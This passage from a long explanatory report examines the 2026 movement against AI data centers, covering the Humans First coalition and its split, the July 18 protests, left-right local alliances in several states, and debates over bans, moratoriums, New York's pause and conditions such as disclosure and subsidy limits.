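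The second argument is about China. Supporters of data centers say the country with the most computing power will lead in AI, and that AI will decide military and economic strength. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, presented Stratos as a national security project and said he was tired of the country "taking years to get stuff done." The Washington Examiner's *We've seen the data center hysterics before* compares today's opponents with the anti-nuclear movement. American utilities ordered more than 40 reactors in 1974 and none after 1978. When the country tried to build reactors again in Georgia, it had lost many of the suppliers and skilled workers it needed, and the project ran years late and billions of dollars over budget.

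The comparison with nuclear power is a fair warning about how hard it is to rebuild an industry. It is weaker evidence of what protest can do, because high interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand also helped end the reactor orders. The race with China doesn't require building on any particular site, either. Stambridge pointed out that the United States already has more data centers than China and asked why such a large one had to be in his state. His objection would be weaker if every county raised it and the number of data centers in the country fell.

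The landowner's argument is the hardest for rural conservatives to dismiss. Shane Holmgren, the largest private seller to Stratos, owns about 16,000 acres of the proposed site. Douglas said the water there is so salty that Holmgren can keep only one cow per 150 acres, compared with one per 20 on the Douglas family's range. Holmgren could use the money from the sale to buy a much better ranch in another state. Douglas feared that if opponents stopped the sale, they would be "one step closer" to telling him what to do with his own land.

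Part of that fear has already come true. Much of Box Elder County had no zoning, which Perry said left the commissioners little power to block Stratos. On the day they banned large data centers, they also zoned all the unzoned land, mostly for agriculture, so owners who had nothing to do with Stratos now face more rules.

Besides a willing seller, Stratos relies on tax breaks, a transfer of public authority and a change to a water right that could affect other ranchers. A conservative can defend Holmgren's right to sell without supporting any of these. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to Trump, takes a position between the two camps. It wants the country to build AI infrastructure but warns against making the public pay for data centers' power.

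### Whether these opponents have left Trump

Truthout called the conservatives in the movement "disgruntled Trumpists," which could mean several things. There is plenty of evidence that they disagree with Trump about data centers, some evidence that they vote against other Republicans over the issue, and very little evidence that they no longer support Trump at all.

In Montour County, residents blamed the companies more than Trump. The Trump yard signs that Samantha Stewart saw in Ypsilanti suggest that their owners still supported him. Bannon, speaking as an ally, called the alliance with technology companies "a trap for Trump." In May, he and Kremer signed an open letter thanking Trump for considering an order to vet dangerous AI models. Greene broke with Trump in late 2025, but largely over other matters, including the release of the Jeffrey Epstein files.

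The Utah primaries show that data centers can hurt Republican officials, but the winners were Republicans too. Before the Stratos controversy, voters mostly asked the campaign of Stephanie Hollist, who beat Adams, whether she was a MAGA Republican or a moderate, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah voters have felt ignored for years*. In a national survey cited by Teirstein and Yoder, 53 percent of conservative Republicans opposed a local data center, compared with 44 percent of moderate ones. This gives little reason to think that opposition comes mainly from Republicans drifting toward the center.

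Democratic victories are harder to interpret. In 2025 Alicia Johnson, a Democrat, won a seat on Georgia's utility board after campaigning on power bills and data centers. But cost overruns at a nuclear plant had also raised bills, and the result alone cannot show whether Trump voters switched parties or stayed home.

Researchers could get better evidence by interviewing the same Trump voters before and after a developer proposed a data center near them. They could then compare any fall in support for Trump with the change among similar voters in places without a project. They would also need to ask about prices and the war with Iran, which could turn the same people against him. As a partial check, they could test whether Republican candidates lost more ground in precincts near proposed sites than in similar precincts elsewhere, though some people who vote against a local Republican may still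 support Trump.

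## Joint protests and the split in Humans First

Humans First, which Amy Kremer chairs, began as an attempt to unite left and right in one national organization. It launched publicly in March 2026 with a wing for each side. It became a conservative group in April, before it organized its national protests against data centers.

### How the group began

The name comes from Joe Allen, a former concert rigger who covered AI for Steve Bannon's *War Room* podcast. Allen's main target is transhumanism, the belief that technology can free people from the limits of human life. He thinks it puts human inventions above God's creation. He still makes this case in churches, and in March 2026 he spoke at First Baptist in Dallas, one of the country's largest megachurches, KION reported.

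In 2025 Allen began looking for a way to unite *War Room* listeners with disaffected liberals, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. That summer he started talks with Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that does research and lobbying on AI risks. Many people in that field fear that AI could destroy humanity. Allen doubts this but found their warnings compelling enough to build a movement on.

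Zhang and a colleague incorporated Humans First in California in January 2026, and CAIS lent it money to start. An early job posting for a *Campaign and Strategy Director* described the group as a "highly ambitious, bipartisan social movement." Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organizer who now works on AI safety, recommended Kremer to lead the right wing. Alexander McCoy, a former Marine and climate advocate who had helped organize events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, led the left. The founders therefore designed the alliance first and then recruited people for it, rather than building on a local fight in which left and right had already worked together.

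### The church hall meeting in New York

Humans First held a series of town halls in March, starting with four Florida cities in the first week. The New York town hall was at St. Michael's Church on Manhattan's Upper West Side. More than 50 people came, according to Spitfire News, or close to 75, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

NBC News reported a crowd that ranged from MAGA conservatives to progressive environmentalists, while Spitfire News thought the audience leaned liberal and noticed clothing that promoted Zohran Mamdani, the city's socialist mayor. All three organizers who spoke had a background on the left. One, Jeremy Ornstein, was a key organizer in the Sunrise Movement, an anti-Trump climate group, from 2018 to 2022. Allen sat in a back corner and did not speak.

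The balance was different in Florida, where Kremer led a group to the state House speaker's office to demand that he pass an AI bill backed by Governor Ron DeSantis. The Florida director of Humans First was also vice chair of a county Republican Party. Even while it was one organization, Humans First seems to have sent mostly conservatives to lobby Republicans and mostly progressives to talk to people in Manhattan.

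Data centers were a minor topic at the church, though some neighbors asked whether the centers would raise their electricity bills. The organizers wanted politicians to refuse money from 11 "Big AI" companies and their major investors, and warned that AI could surpass human intelligence and kill everyone. McCoy said he had talked with people whose politics he did not share. He said he wanted to fight with them over other issues, but "not under the tyranny of Skynet," the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films.

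### The split

Exactly a month later, Humans First announced that it was now an organization of "grassroots conservatives" led by Kremer, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). She said the joint group had been a great idea in theory but "it just wasn't going to work," because the left and right use different words and operate differently. She gave Transformer a more political reason, saying that the left wing disliked Trump and she had never wanted Harris to win, so their followers would disagree too. She said a movement cannot achieve anything if its members don't trust the people they work with.

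The left-wing organizers gave a more tactical explanation in *Michigan Lead Organizer*, a job posting for the new group they were forming. They wrote that Humans First had decided "the fastest path to federal legislation" was to have two organizations with similar policy goals, one for conservatives and one for progressives and liberals. They described their own group as "spun out of the same founding team" and still used a Humans First email address for applications. According to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* (2026), the Washington Post combined both explanations in a June 2026 report, which said organizers had concluded that the two sides spoke different political languages and needed separate strategies.

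Pressure from Trump's allies probably contributed to the split as well. Half an hour into the church meeting, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, shared an essay attacking the group and called it "a censorship power play." His post got more than 21 million views, and Elon Musk shared it the next morning. Transformer considered such criticism a significant cause of the split, since Trump listened to several of the critics and has a record of distrusting groups friendly with Democrats. This fits Kremer's account, because a leader who needs the trust of Trump voters has more reason to leave a joint organization after the president's advisers attack it.

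The split may have changed little in practice, because the two wings had been largely separate from the start. But Allen, the conservative who had first imagined the group, left because of it. He admitted that nonpartisanship might be "a pipe dream" but did not want to give it up.

### What became of the left wing

In May the new left-of-center group offered a salary of $250,000 to $300,000 for a director who could help pass a federal AI law between 2027 and 2030, according to *Executive Director* (2026). It also wanted two organizers in Michigan, who would probably work mainly with unions and on campuses, and secondarily with data center coalitions.

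By August the separation was still unfinished, McCoy had left, and neither group had announced an executive director. That month an unnamed organization advertised for an *Operations Director / Manager* (2026) and said it would launch publicly in late summer. Its staff came from the climate movement, civil rights organizations, national unions and progressive campaigns. The advertisement did not mention Humans First, but the organization was probably the same group, since its demands were nearly identical.

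Kremer's side moved faster, hiring six advisers and staff members, many of them from Trump's campaigns or the wider MAGA movement, and turning to data centers. In October it published an "America First AI Policy" that included export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). The two groups may still want similar rules for AI companies, but progressives would find it hard to support the visa restrictions.

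Humans First split before it called for protests against data centers, which matters for any claim about a national coalition. It had a left and a right wing while its main campaign was about political donations, but by the time it called for those protests, it was a conservative organization that hoped others would join.

### The protests of July 18, 2026

In June, Humans First announced a day of protest with rallies in at least 13 places in five states. It mainly wanted to give conservatives a voice but said anyone could take part, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers*. It then invited local groups to sign up through social media. On July 18 there were 142 protests in 42 states, as The New Republic reported in *The Data Center Protests Looked Typical. They Were Anything But*. Texas had the most, with 18, followed by Georgia with 11 and California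 with eight.

These numbers count places, not people. Humans First had no tally of attendance ready afterward, and no national total exists. Turnout is known for only a few sites:

| Place | Protesters | What is known about their politics |
|---|---|---|
| Imperial County, California | About 50 | A left-leaning resident helped lead the protest |
| Kenilworth, New Jersey | More than 30 | Democrats, Republicans and people unhappy with both parties |
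| Charles Town, West Virginia | 12 to 15 | Signs of support for Democrats |
| Atlanta, Georgia | About a dozen | Not reported; people came from smaller towns with large projects |
| Tyler, Texas | About a dozen | The organizer, a first-time activist, calls herself a "political nomad" |

About 120 people protested at the five sites in total, fewer than half the number who went to a single planning commission meeting in Montour County, Pennsylvania. If those sites were typical, about 3,300 people protested nationwide. The real number could be quite different, because the five sites are a small, non-random sample. The weather was also bad at the two largest, with heat above 100 degrees in Imperial County and smoke and flooding in Kenilworth.

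The small crowds do not show that opposition is weak, since in most places residents were already voicing it at council meetings, where they can press the officials who decide. But the turnout gives little support to Kremer's comparison with the Tea Party. Still, the protests took place in many locations, and 142 local organizers are useful to a national group even if each brings only a dozen people.

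People on the left ran some of the events. Ivan DelSol, the left-leaning resident in Imperial County, called using so much fresh water for AI "dystopian". *The newest bipartisan issue* (Weisberger, 2026) reported that members of No Data Centers Hernando County, in Florida, joined in although they want a permanent ban. Humans First rejects even a national moratorium. It also enlisted Green Party figures and activists aligned with the Democrats, according to *The hidden left-wing network powering a 'conservative' rebellion* (Schmad, 2026).

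Paul Steidler, who supports data centers, attended the protest in Charles Town and concluded in *On the Ground at the “National” Day of Protests Against Data Centers* that nothing showed Humans First to be a conservative organization. Two people were there when the protest began, and he left a little over half an hour later, so he may have missed latecomers. One protester chanted "No GOP data centers" and another wore a T-shirt for a Democratic candidate. The group's leaders are plainly conservatives, and Steidler's evidence supports only the narrower point that the protesters in one town were not.

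Chris Barron, the group's spokesperson, did not deny that liberals had brought anti-Trump signs to the protests. He answered that Trump's movement had grown by turning people into Republican voters, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026). That is an odd basis for a coalition, since it treats left-wing allies as future converts. Paul Messersmith-Glavin, writing in Truthout, similarly hoped to win over Trump supporters.

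Kremer's public appeals were also aimed mainly at the right. On its campaign page, *Big Tech is building in your backyard. You weren't asked*, Humans First praised "patriots" from rural communities that urban elites had forgotten. A socialist could share the complaint about secret deals but would probably not feel the page was meant for them. Many of the protesters may never have seen it, because they already belonged to a local campaign and only needed to know when the protest was.

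### Kenilworth, New Jersey

Kenilworth is a blue-collar borough of about two square miles. In August 2025 CoreWeave, a cloud computing company that began as a cryptocurrency miner, announced that it would operate a 108-acre site covering about 8 percent of the borough. The drug company Merck had its headquarters there until 2024.

CoreWeave broke ground that November on a $1.8 billion complex, helped by a state tax credit of $250 million over five years. The credit equals about 14 percent of the investment, roughly twice the share Stream has sought for its data center in western New York. Large steel pylons went up on residential streets without explanation. In the spring of 2026 residents learned that the company was apparently planning three data centers. Nobody had consulted them, and construction was already under way. Opponents elsewhere have most often stopped projects before construction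 began.

Local teenagers began knocking on doors to explain the project to adults who knew less about AI. They also filed requests for public records. Shawn Smith, who lives across the street from the site, told a television station that he worried about water and electricity bills. In May residents brought cowbells and whistles to a council meeting. On June 16 more than 100 people packed into an overheated room and the hallway outside for a meeting that ran nearly five hours.

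Mayor Linda Karlovitch replied that CoreWeave would pay significant property taxes and that its closed-loop cooling meant "there will be no water use." Opponents dispute this, and even if it is close to true, closed-loop cooling usually takes more electricity, which is a drawback in the PJM region.

#### The protest

Renee Spaziani, one of the residents fighting the data center, said she had seen an ad for the national protest on Facebook and decided that Kenilworth needed the attention. Transformer found no record that Humans First had paid for an ad, only the group's ordinary posts. Some progressives emailed Spaziani beforehand because they worried about what else the group stood for. She dismissed their concerns, as she considers herself neither left nor right. She learned from a journalist only on the day of the protest that Kremer had helped organize the rally that preceded the attack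 on the Capitol on January 6, 2021.

More than 30 people chanted "We want water, not AI!" outside the borough hall in heavy rain, then marched to the construction site. One of them, Jennifer Wilkes from nearby Roselle Park, told The New Republic that she supports Trump and, in most circumstances, the immigration enforcement agency ICE. "The best thing that ever happened is CoreWeave brought our political parties together," she said. Tony Faber, from Scotch Plains, runs a small regular protest against Trump beside a highway. He hopes the fight will help break up the system of corporate tax breaks in New Jersey and in the Democratic Party.

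As the crowd dispersed, Wilkes said she was worried about "hardcore Muslims" taking over New York City. She then went up to Faber and told him she agreed with his "Free Palestine" shirt. The exchange shows how confusing the movement can look from outside, but it was only one friendly conversation, and neither Transformer nor The New Republic described the two planning anything together.

The months of council meetings are better evidence of cooperation. Wilkes said she belonged to about six volunteer groups around New Jersey, and she praised the young activists who had forced officials to release information. She did not recognize the name Humans First, and most of the other protesters seemed to know little more about the group than its name. Kremer's organization set a date for the protest and brought some press coverage, but the local campaign had existed for months without it.

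### Other local alliances

In Kalkaska County, Michigan, people on the left and right came together against a plan by the company Rocklocker to build a data center and power plant on 1,400 acres of public land. Rocklocker promised millions in tax revenue. The project stalled after a crowded township meeting on November 17, 2025, where the musician Seth Bernard, who had helped rally the county against the plan, hugged conservative neighbors.

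In January, Bernard described the campaign to the DSA chapter in Traverse City. According to Wheeler and Dunlap, he said some conservatives homeschool their children and don't want companies to test AI products on them, while some evangelicals see the technology as "masquerading as a False God." These objections are close to Joe Allen's and have little to do with bills or water. Bernard told the socialists that the fight could lead to working-class solidarity. His conservative neighbors may not have shared that aim, and his account is the only source for their views.

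Convergence's *Is Data Center Resistance a New Vehicle for Multiracial Democracy?* gives two more examples. Historically Black neighborhoods in Memphis, Tennessee, have joined majority-white communities across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, in opposing the infrastructure for Musk's AI company. In Michigan, activists from "Stop the Steal," the campaign that denied Trump's defeat in 2020, have worked alongside the DSA.

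Either could be a remarkable alliance, but each is described in a single sentence that mentions no group, meeting or joint decision. The Memphis example is also more about race than party. Many white residents of Southaven may well be Republicans, since Mississippi votes heavily Republican, but an alliance across racial lines is not necessarily one between left and right. Residents on both sides of the state line share an interest because air pollution from gas turbines crosses it.

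Convergence describes Ashland, Kentucky, in more detail. In May 2026 residents learned that the company TeraWulf planned a one-gigawatt data center near the town, which had lost its steel plant and much of its economy. People who had never been to a council meeting began to speak against it, without an organization leading them. The Kentucky People's Union, a left-wing group that campaigns on housing and teaches its members how racism has broken up past alliances, is now joining the opposition and trying to organize it. It is too early to say whether the group's conservative neighbors will accept it.

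### How closely the two sides worked together

Cooperation can mean sharing an organization, coordinating between separate groups, turning up at the same events or just opposing the same thing. This table ranks the cases from closest to loosest:

| Degree of cooperation | Case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shared organization | Humans First, until April 2026 | Formal left and right wings, but before its data center protests |
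| Coordination between separate groups | Box Elder County, Utah | A Republican referendum organizer and an environmental scientist answered questions together at a public meeting; both ranchers' and environmentalists' allies describe joint work |
| Coordination between separate groups | Murdock, Nebraska | Conservative farmers and the Sierra Club formed an alliance and argued their case at a public meeting |
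| Coordination between separate groups | Montour County, Pennsylvania | An environmental group's organizer spent months mobilizing residents, many of them Trump supporters |
| Coordination, reported by one side | Ypsilanti Township, Michigan | A left-wing campaigner says her group coordinates with Republicans |
| Action at the same events | Kenilworth, New Jersey | Supporters and opponents of Trump protested together after months of local meetings |
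| Action at the same events | Kalkaska County, Michigan | A left-wing organizer and conservative neighbors opposed the project at a township meeting |
| Alliance reported without details | Memphis and Southaven | One sentence in an article by supporters |
| Same day, separate events | Most of the July 18 protests | Local organizers ran their own events under a national call |
| Same project only | The STAMP site, New York | Residents testified as neighbors, with no known tie between left-wing groups and Trump voters |

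Some of these positions are uncertain. Ypsilanti would move down if the coordination were only an occasional phone call, and Memphis could move up far if someone described the joint work. Kenilworth is hard to place because a loose group of residents can work together closely without a name, membership list or formal agreement.

Journalists also look for unlikely friendships. A Trump supporter beside a man in a "Free Palestine" shirt makes a better story than a meeting where the two sides sat apart, so published accounts probably exaggerate how often left and right work together.

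Humans First, the only shared organization in the table, lasted about a month in public. Its two wings had to agree on a message, a leader and a relationship with the president, whereas the farmers and environmentalists in Murdock had to agree only that they did not want a data center there.

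## Whether to ban, pause or set conditions

The farmers and environmentalists in Murdock could unite against one project without agreeing on what should happen to the next one. A law has to cover future projects too, and opponents of data centers disagree about how to treat them. Some would ban new data centers outright, some would halt construction until better rules exist, and others would let companies build on stricter terms.

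### Permanent bans

On June 2, 2026, voters in Monterey Park, a Los Angeles suburb of about 62,000 people, approved Measure NDC, a permanent ban on data centers. The measure grew out of a fight over a 250,000-square-foot data center that HMC Capital, an Australian asset manager, wanted to build on the site of an office building. *Monterey Park voters approve Measure NDC, banning power-hungry data centers* (Hayes, 2026) reports that Steven Kung, a co-founder of No Data Center Monterey Park, said the project would have tripled the city's electricity use. That is plausible, since the homes in a city of that size draw roughly 25 megawatts on average and the project would have needed about 50 at its peak.

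HMC withdrew its application in April, before the vote, so the ban affects only future proposals. Only another citywide vote can overturn it (The Real Deal, 2026), so the city council cannot make an exception for a quieter or smaller project. Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure* put the tax revenue expected from HMC's project at about $5 million a year, or about $80 per resident.

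A ban suits people who object to AI itself, because limits on noise or water would not address their objection. Stop the Data Center, the campaign in Ypsilanti, does not want the Los Alamos project built anywhere. But bans also appeal to people with narrower concerns, as in Box Elder County, where Republican commissioners banned large data centers after approving one.

### Moratoriums

A moratorium attracts people who want a ban as well as people who only want time to write rules. Groton, Connecticut, paused data centers larger than 5,000 square feet for a year and later banned those larger than 12,500, according to AI Now Institute's *Moratoriums*. Seattle recently became the largest American city with a moratorium. Engelfried (2026) reported in *The data center backlash that's uniting America* that environmentalists and socialists in Seattle had held panel discussions before anyone publicly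 announced a large project there. Opponents were already organized when news broke in April 2026 that four companies wanted to build at least five large data centers.

Food & Water Watch, the environmental group that helped mobilize residents in Montour County, wants a national halt. In June it sent Congress a letter from more than 520 organizations and helped launch a coalition to support local campaigns, according to its *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Emily Wurth, the group's organizing director, said the pause should allow people to consider "not how, but if" the industry can operate responsibly. A developer could reasonably read that as a first step toward a ban. The signers it names include Greenpeace, Honor the Earth and several progressive groups, but no conservative ones.

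The idea has spread further in state legislatures. The Rockefeller Institute (2026), a public policy research center in New York, listed 14 states that had considered a moratorium by June, including Oklahoma, South Carolina and South Dakota, where Republicans dominate. Virginia's bill would cover data centers as small as one megawatt, while bills in four other states would start at 100 megawatts. Only the legislatures of Maine and New York had passed a moratorium. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed her state's bill in April because it had no exemption for a project at a former mill in the town of Jay.

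#### The federal bill

The strictest national proposal is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on March 25. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale," whatever its size. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling for individual components or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. Companies could not start or continue construction at any of these sites, or upgrade them.

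The bill's halt would last until Congress passed laws that met a list of conditions and expressly ended it. Under those laws, the federal government would have to approve AI products before release, and the public would have to share in the wealth that AI companies create. New data centers could not raise consumers' bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and affected communities could reject them.

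Conservatives also want many of these conditions. Residents in Montour and Box Elder counties objected to higher bills, tax breaks and decisions made without consulting them. Even federal approval of AI products resembles the vetting of dangerous models that Steve Bannon and Amy Kremer supported in May. The disagreement is over whether to stop construction nationwide until Congress has accepted the whole list.

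In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), Sanders argues that Congress is far behind AI technology and that a few billionaires should not decide the technology's future alone. To keep other countries from getting ahead, the bill would ban exports of AI hardware to any country without comparable laws. The ban could slow countries that depend on American chips, but not those that make their own.

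WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) called the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber. When Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced the House version on June 24, all nine cosponsors were fellow Democrats, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

### New York's two versions of a pause

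New York is the first state to pause permits for large data centers, but its legislature and governor prefer different kinds of pause. The legislature acted first, passing the Responsible Data Center Development Act on June 4, 2026, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Advocates had wanted a three-year pause. Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie called the final bill, which sets a one-year pause, a compromise, according to WAMC's *New York to adopt nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026).

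Governor Kathy Hochul had said that municipalities should decide for themselves (Dalban, 2026, *New York state gets one step closer to a data center moratorium*). But on July 14 she imposed a statewide pause by executive order. Her office said an order was faster than working out the legislation with lawmakers, and that she might still sign the bill (Hughes and Chayes, 2026, *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*).

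| | Hochul's order | The legislature's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Position in early December 2026 | In force since July 14 | Passed, but not signed |
| Size at which the pause applies | 50 megawatts | 20 megawatts |
| What stops | Certain permits from the state Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) | All new DEC approvals |
| Length | Until the state finishes an environmental study | One year from signing |
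| Projects that escape the pause | Those whose DEC applications were complete by July 14 | Those already under construction |
| Renewable power | No fixed share | One third by 2030 and 90 percent by 2040, for data centers of 5 megawatts or more |
| Money for host communities | Advice to help towns negotiate | Compulsory for new data centers of 20 megawatts or more |

The difference in size affects relatively few projects. At the end of 2025, 48 large projects had asked to connect to New York's grid. Together they would need about 12,000 megawatts, an average of 250 each. The five data center proposals that the Rockefeller Institute described in June ranged from 180 to 635 megawatts, so both versions would cover all five. Still, Laura Shindell of Food & Water Watch objected that the order leaves out some smaller projects that residents oppose.

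The length of the pause is a bigger problem in both the order and the bill. Hochul presented her order as a one-year pause, but it sets no deadline for the study that would end it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause Under Executive Order* (2026). The pause could end early or last for years. The bill gives the state up to 18 months to finish a similar study but ends the pause after 12, so the DEC could begin approving projects six months before the study is finished.

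Towns can still approve data centers under either version, because the bill and the order pause only state permits. Both also exempt facilities used mainly for research, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). A center like the one planned in Ypsilanti, which the University of Michigan insists is for research, might be exempt from such a pause.

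The bill and the order differ more in what happens after the pause. The bill would permanently require developers to hold a public hearing in the host community at least three months before the DEC approved a large project. Developers would also have to pay construction workers prevailing wages and use American iron and steel. Hochul said data centers would have to generate their own energy or pay a premium for power from the grid, but according to DLA Piper, the order tells regulators to consider ways of charging them. The regulators have until February 12, 2027, to publish a proposal on connecting large users.

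Opponents of the pause warned that companies would build elsewhere. President Trump called the pause a "terrible decision" that would deprive New York of jobs and tax revenue (King, 2026, *Hochul pushes back as Trump blasts her data center moratorium*). Mark McManus, who leads the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, said Hochul was "taking her ball and going home." Ed Nadeau, president of the New York State Pipe Trades Association, told Dalban that he objected only to the bill's 12-month pause, not to its rules on hearings, wages or renewable power.

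The industry lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in *The New Republic* that companies worried less about New York itself than about the precedent it set. Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026) likewise suggested that other governors might copy Hochul by issuing an order while they negotiated a law.

State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who sponsored the bill, spoke at a rally on December 2 while the bill was on its way to Hochul, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026). Hochul has until the end of the month to decide. A veto would leave the state with Hochul's pause, which a governor can lift alone, and Davis Wright Tremaine considers it unsettled whether she had the authority to impose it.

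### Conditions without a pause

#### Ending tax breaks

Ending tax breaks is popular with both socialists and conservatives because it lets companies build, but only with their own money. Kasia Tarczynska of Good Jobs First, which tracks subsidies, said many states were considering bills to pause or end these tax breaks, according to WXXI News' *New York eyes nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026).

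The news site New York Focus found that a $77 million subsidy for one data center in New York had produced a single permanent job, Dalban reported in June. That is about 20 times the subsidy per permanent job in Stream's first proposal at STAMP. Hochul has been discussing with lawmakers an end to sales tax exemptions and other subsidies, according to the Rockland County Business Journal, but this would require legislation. The building trades would probably oppose it, since they fought the repeal of a similar exemption in Virginia.

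#### Charging companies for their power

If a company cancels a data center or uses less power than it requested, other customers may have to pay for power lines and substations that nobody needs. Regulators can reduce this risk by putting data centers in a separate class with its own rates or by making companies pay part of the cost in advance. New York's bill would create a separate class, although utilities would have until 2030 to propose the rates. Under Hochul's order, regulators are considering advance payments and an insurance pool that data centers would pay into.

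The Trump administration has instead relied on voluntary agreements. In March 2026, technology companies promised the White House that they would cover the cost of the power their data centers need. The agreements could help households if companies honor them. But state commissions set retail rates, so households would have little protection until a commission wrote the promise into a rate or a utility wrote it into a contract.

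Texas has also avoided a pause. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, issued recommendations on data centers in June. Unlike Hochul's July order, which immediately affected pending permits, they change nothing until an agency or the legislature acts on them. Texas lawmakers next meet in regular session in January 2027, and developers can keep building in the meantime.

#### Public ownership

Tucson's socialists want the public to own the electric utility. This is probably the proposal least likely to unite left and right, because even conservative writers who share their complaint about utilities prefer remedies such as neighborhood batteries.

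#### Disclosure

Disclosure rules leave the decision on a project to local officials but give residents information beforehand. New York's bill would require a developer to give residents at least 30 days' notice of the hearing. The notice would have to state how much energy and water the project would use and list every tax break the developer had received or was seeking. The federal bill would also require public reports after construction, every quarter, on each data center's water use, noise, emissions, wages and jobs.

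These rules would address the complaint about nondisclosure agreements more directly than a moratorium, which could expire with the agreements still in place. They would do little for residents who already know what a company plans and still don't want it.

#### What Humans First asks for

Kremer accuses Republicans of giving big technology companies a "free pass," but she and some organizers of the July 18 protests reject moratoriums like New York's. Organizers asked for openness during project planning, protection of natural resources and public health, and benefits such as well-paid union jobs. They also wanted a way to hold developers accountable for broken promises.

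A Democratic legislator could put most of this list into a bill, apart from the rejection of a moratorium, and New York's bill already includes much of it. The request for union jobs is surprising from protests called by a group of Trump supporters. It may reflect the views of the left-leaning organizers who joined in as much as Kremer's own.

### The arguments over a moratorium

The best argument for a pause is that small towns cannot judge these projects on their own. Gay Nicholson, who opposes a large data center in Lansing, New York, said volunteers on planning boards should not have to defend their towns against "billionaires and their white-shoe law firms." A state can hire engineers and study the grid as a whole. Leaving the decision to one town also makes little sense if customers throughout a utility's territory bear the costs.

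A pause also gives opponents bargaining power, because without one companies can keep building while legislators argue.

One argument against a moratorium is that a year without new permits can leave a pipefitter out of work for a year, even if the state later approves every project. A moratorium also stops good projects along with bad ones. Mills, for example, wanted to protect redevelopment at the mill in Jay, which many opponents of building on farmland might have preferred to a rural site. A state that already knows it wants data centers to pay for their own grid connections can require that without stopping construction first.

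A pause in one state may send investment to another, while a national pause would raise concerns about competition with China in AI. Either way, a moratorium that expires before officials write new rules delays jobs and tax revenue without improving the projects.

#### When a refused project moves

For people who fear pollution or noise, the most serious objection to local bans and moratoriums is that they may send a project to someone else's town. In South Carolina, residents are fighting a data center complex that would cover about 1,600 acres in Colleton County. Developers turned to Colleton after their plan for a comparable complex fell through in a Georgia county where most residents are white, according to Capital B, a news organization that covers Black communities. *Who will pay to run the Colleton County data center?* (Teague, 2025) identifies the Colleton developer as Eagle Rock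 Partners and places the site near Green Pond.

Convergence describes the move as one from a largely white community to a Black one. That fits the residents Capital B interviewed near the site, but not Colleton County as a whole. Capital B has called the county majority-Black, but the 2020 census counted more white than Black residents.

The order of events does not prove that the developers chose the new site because of race. Colleton had also made it easier to build data centers in rural areas, through a zoning ordinance that the Southern Environmental Law Center has sued to block. Those looser rules may have attracted the project, though the result for Black residents would be much the same.

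Opposition sometimes moves a project only a short distance. AI Now Institute reports that one project met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line to Mississippi, where it affects the same air and water. Data Center Watch's totals don't show how often this happens, because they count a new proposal nearby as a separate project.

The AI Now Institute concludes that states and Congress should also impose moratoriums, so that developers cannot look for the county with the weakest rules. An opponent of moratoriums could use the same cases to argue for minimum standards everywhere. Either policy would help Colleton County more than another local refusal in Georgia would.

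### Demands that all the groups could sign

Disclosure has the widest support. Krystal Two Bulls, the Sierra Club, AFSCME and Humans First all object to secret deals, and the building trades lose little if a company has to reveal its name and its demand for water and power. Together, they could demand that companies disclose this before any public body votes on a rezoning or a tax break. For projects near tribal land, they would also have to demand that the tribe be included from the start, since the Tonawanda Seneca and the Sault Ste. Marie Tribe both want a say before anyone decides.

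Another option is to make companies' promises enforceable. The AFL-CIO wants governments to recover subsidies when companies break their promises, and the July 18 organizers asked for something similar. A contract could limit noise and water use, set fines for exceeding those limits, and require a company to repay its tax break if it did not create the promised jobs.

Nearly everyone also agrees that households should not pay for a data center's power, but the agreement weakens when legislators propose specific ways to prevent it. Illinois unions fought standards that would have made data centers supply their own electricity. The coalition would probably lose the building trades if it demanded an end to all subsidies or a local veto, although farmers, socialists and tribes might support both.

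Meeting even the widely shared demands would leave some opponents unsatisfied. People in Ypsilanti already know that Los Alamos plans to use most of the data center's computing power for work that includes nuclear weapons, and making the contract public would not lead those who object to the weapons to accept the data center.

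## Disagreements over race, immigration, gender and tactics

People who sign the same demand for open contracts may disagree about nearly everything else. Samantha Stewart, who calls her group in Ypsilanti "very trans," coordinates with Republican neighbors who may have voted for Trump, whose administration moved in 2025 to bar transgender people from military service.

Immigration divides people who dislike technology companies. Steve Bannon objects to the visas those companies use to hire skilled foreign workers, an objection that Paul Messersmith-Glavin called racist in Truthout. Activists in Memphis call the placement of data centers environmental racism, a charge that may puzzle residents of a mostly white farm county facing a similar project. The Michigan organizer Seth Bernard told Unicorn Riot that data centers hurt Black, brown and Indigenous communities most, but that poor white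 people had also long been denied clean, affordable water.

Some opponents would leave these disagreements alone and talk only about data centers. Others want to use the contact to change their allies' minds.

### Keeping to the single issue

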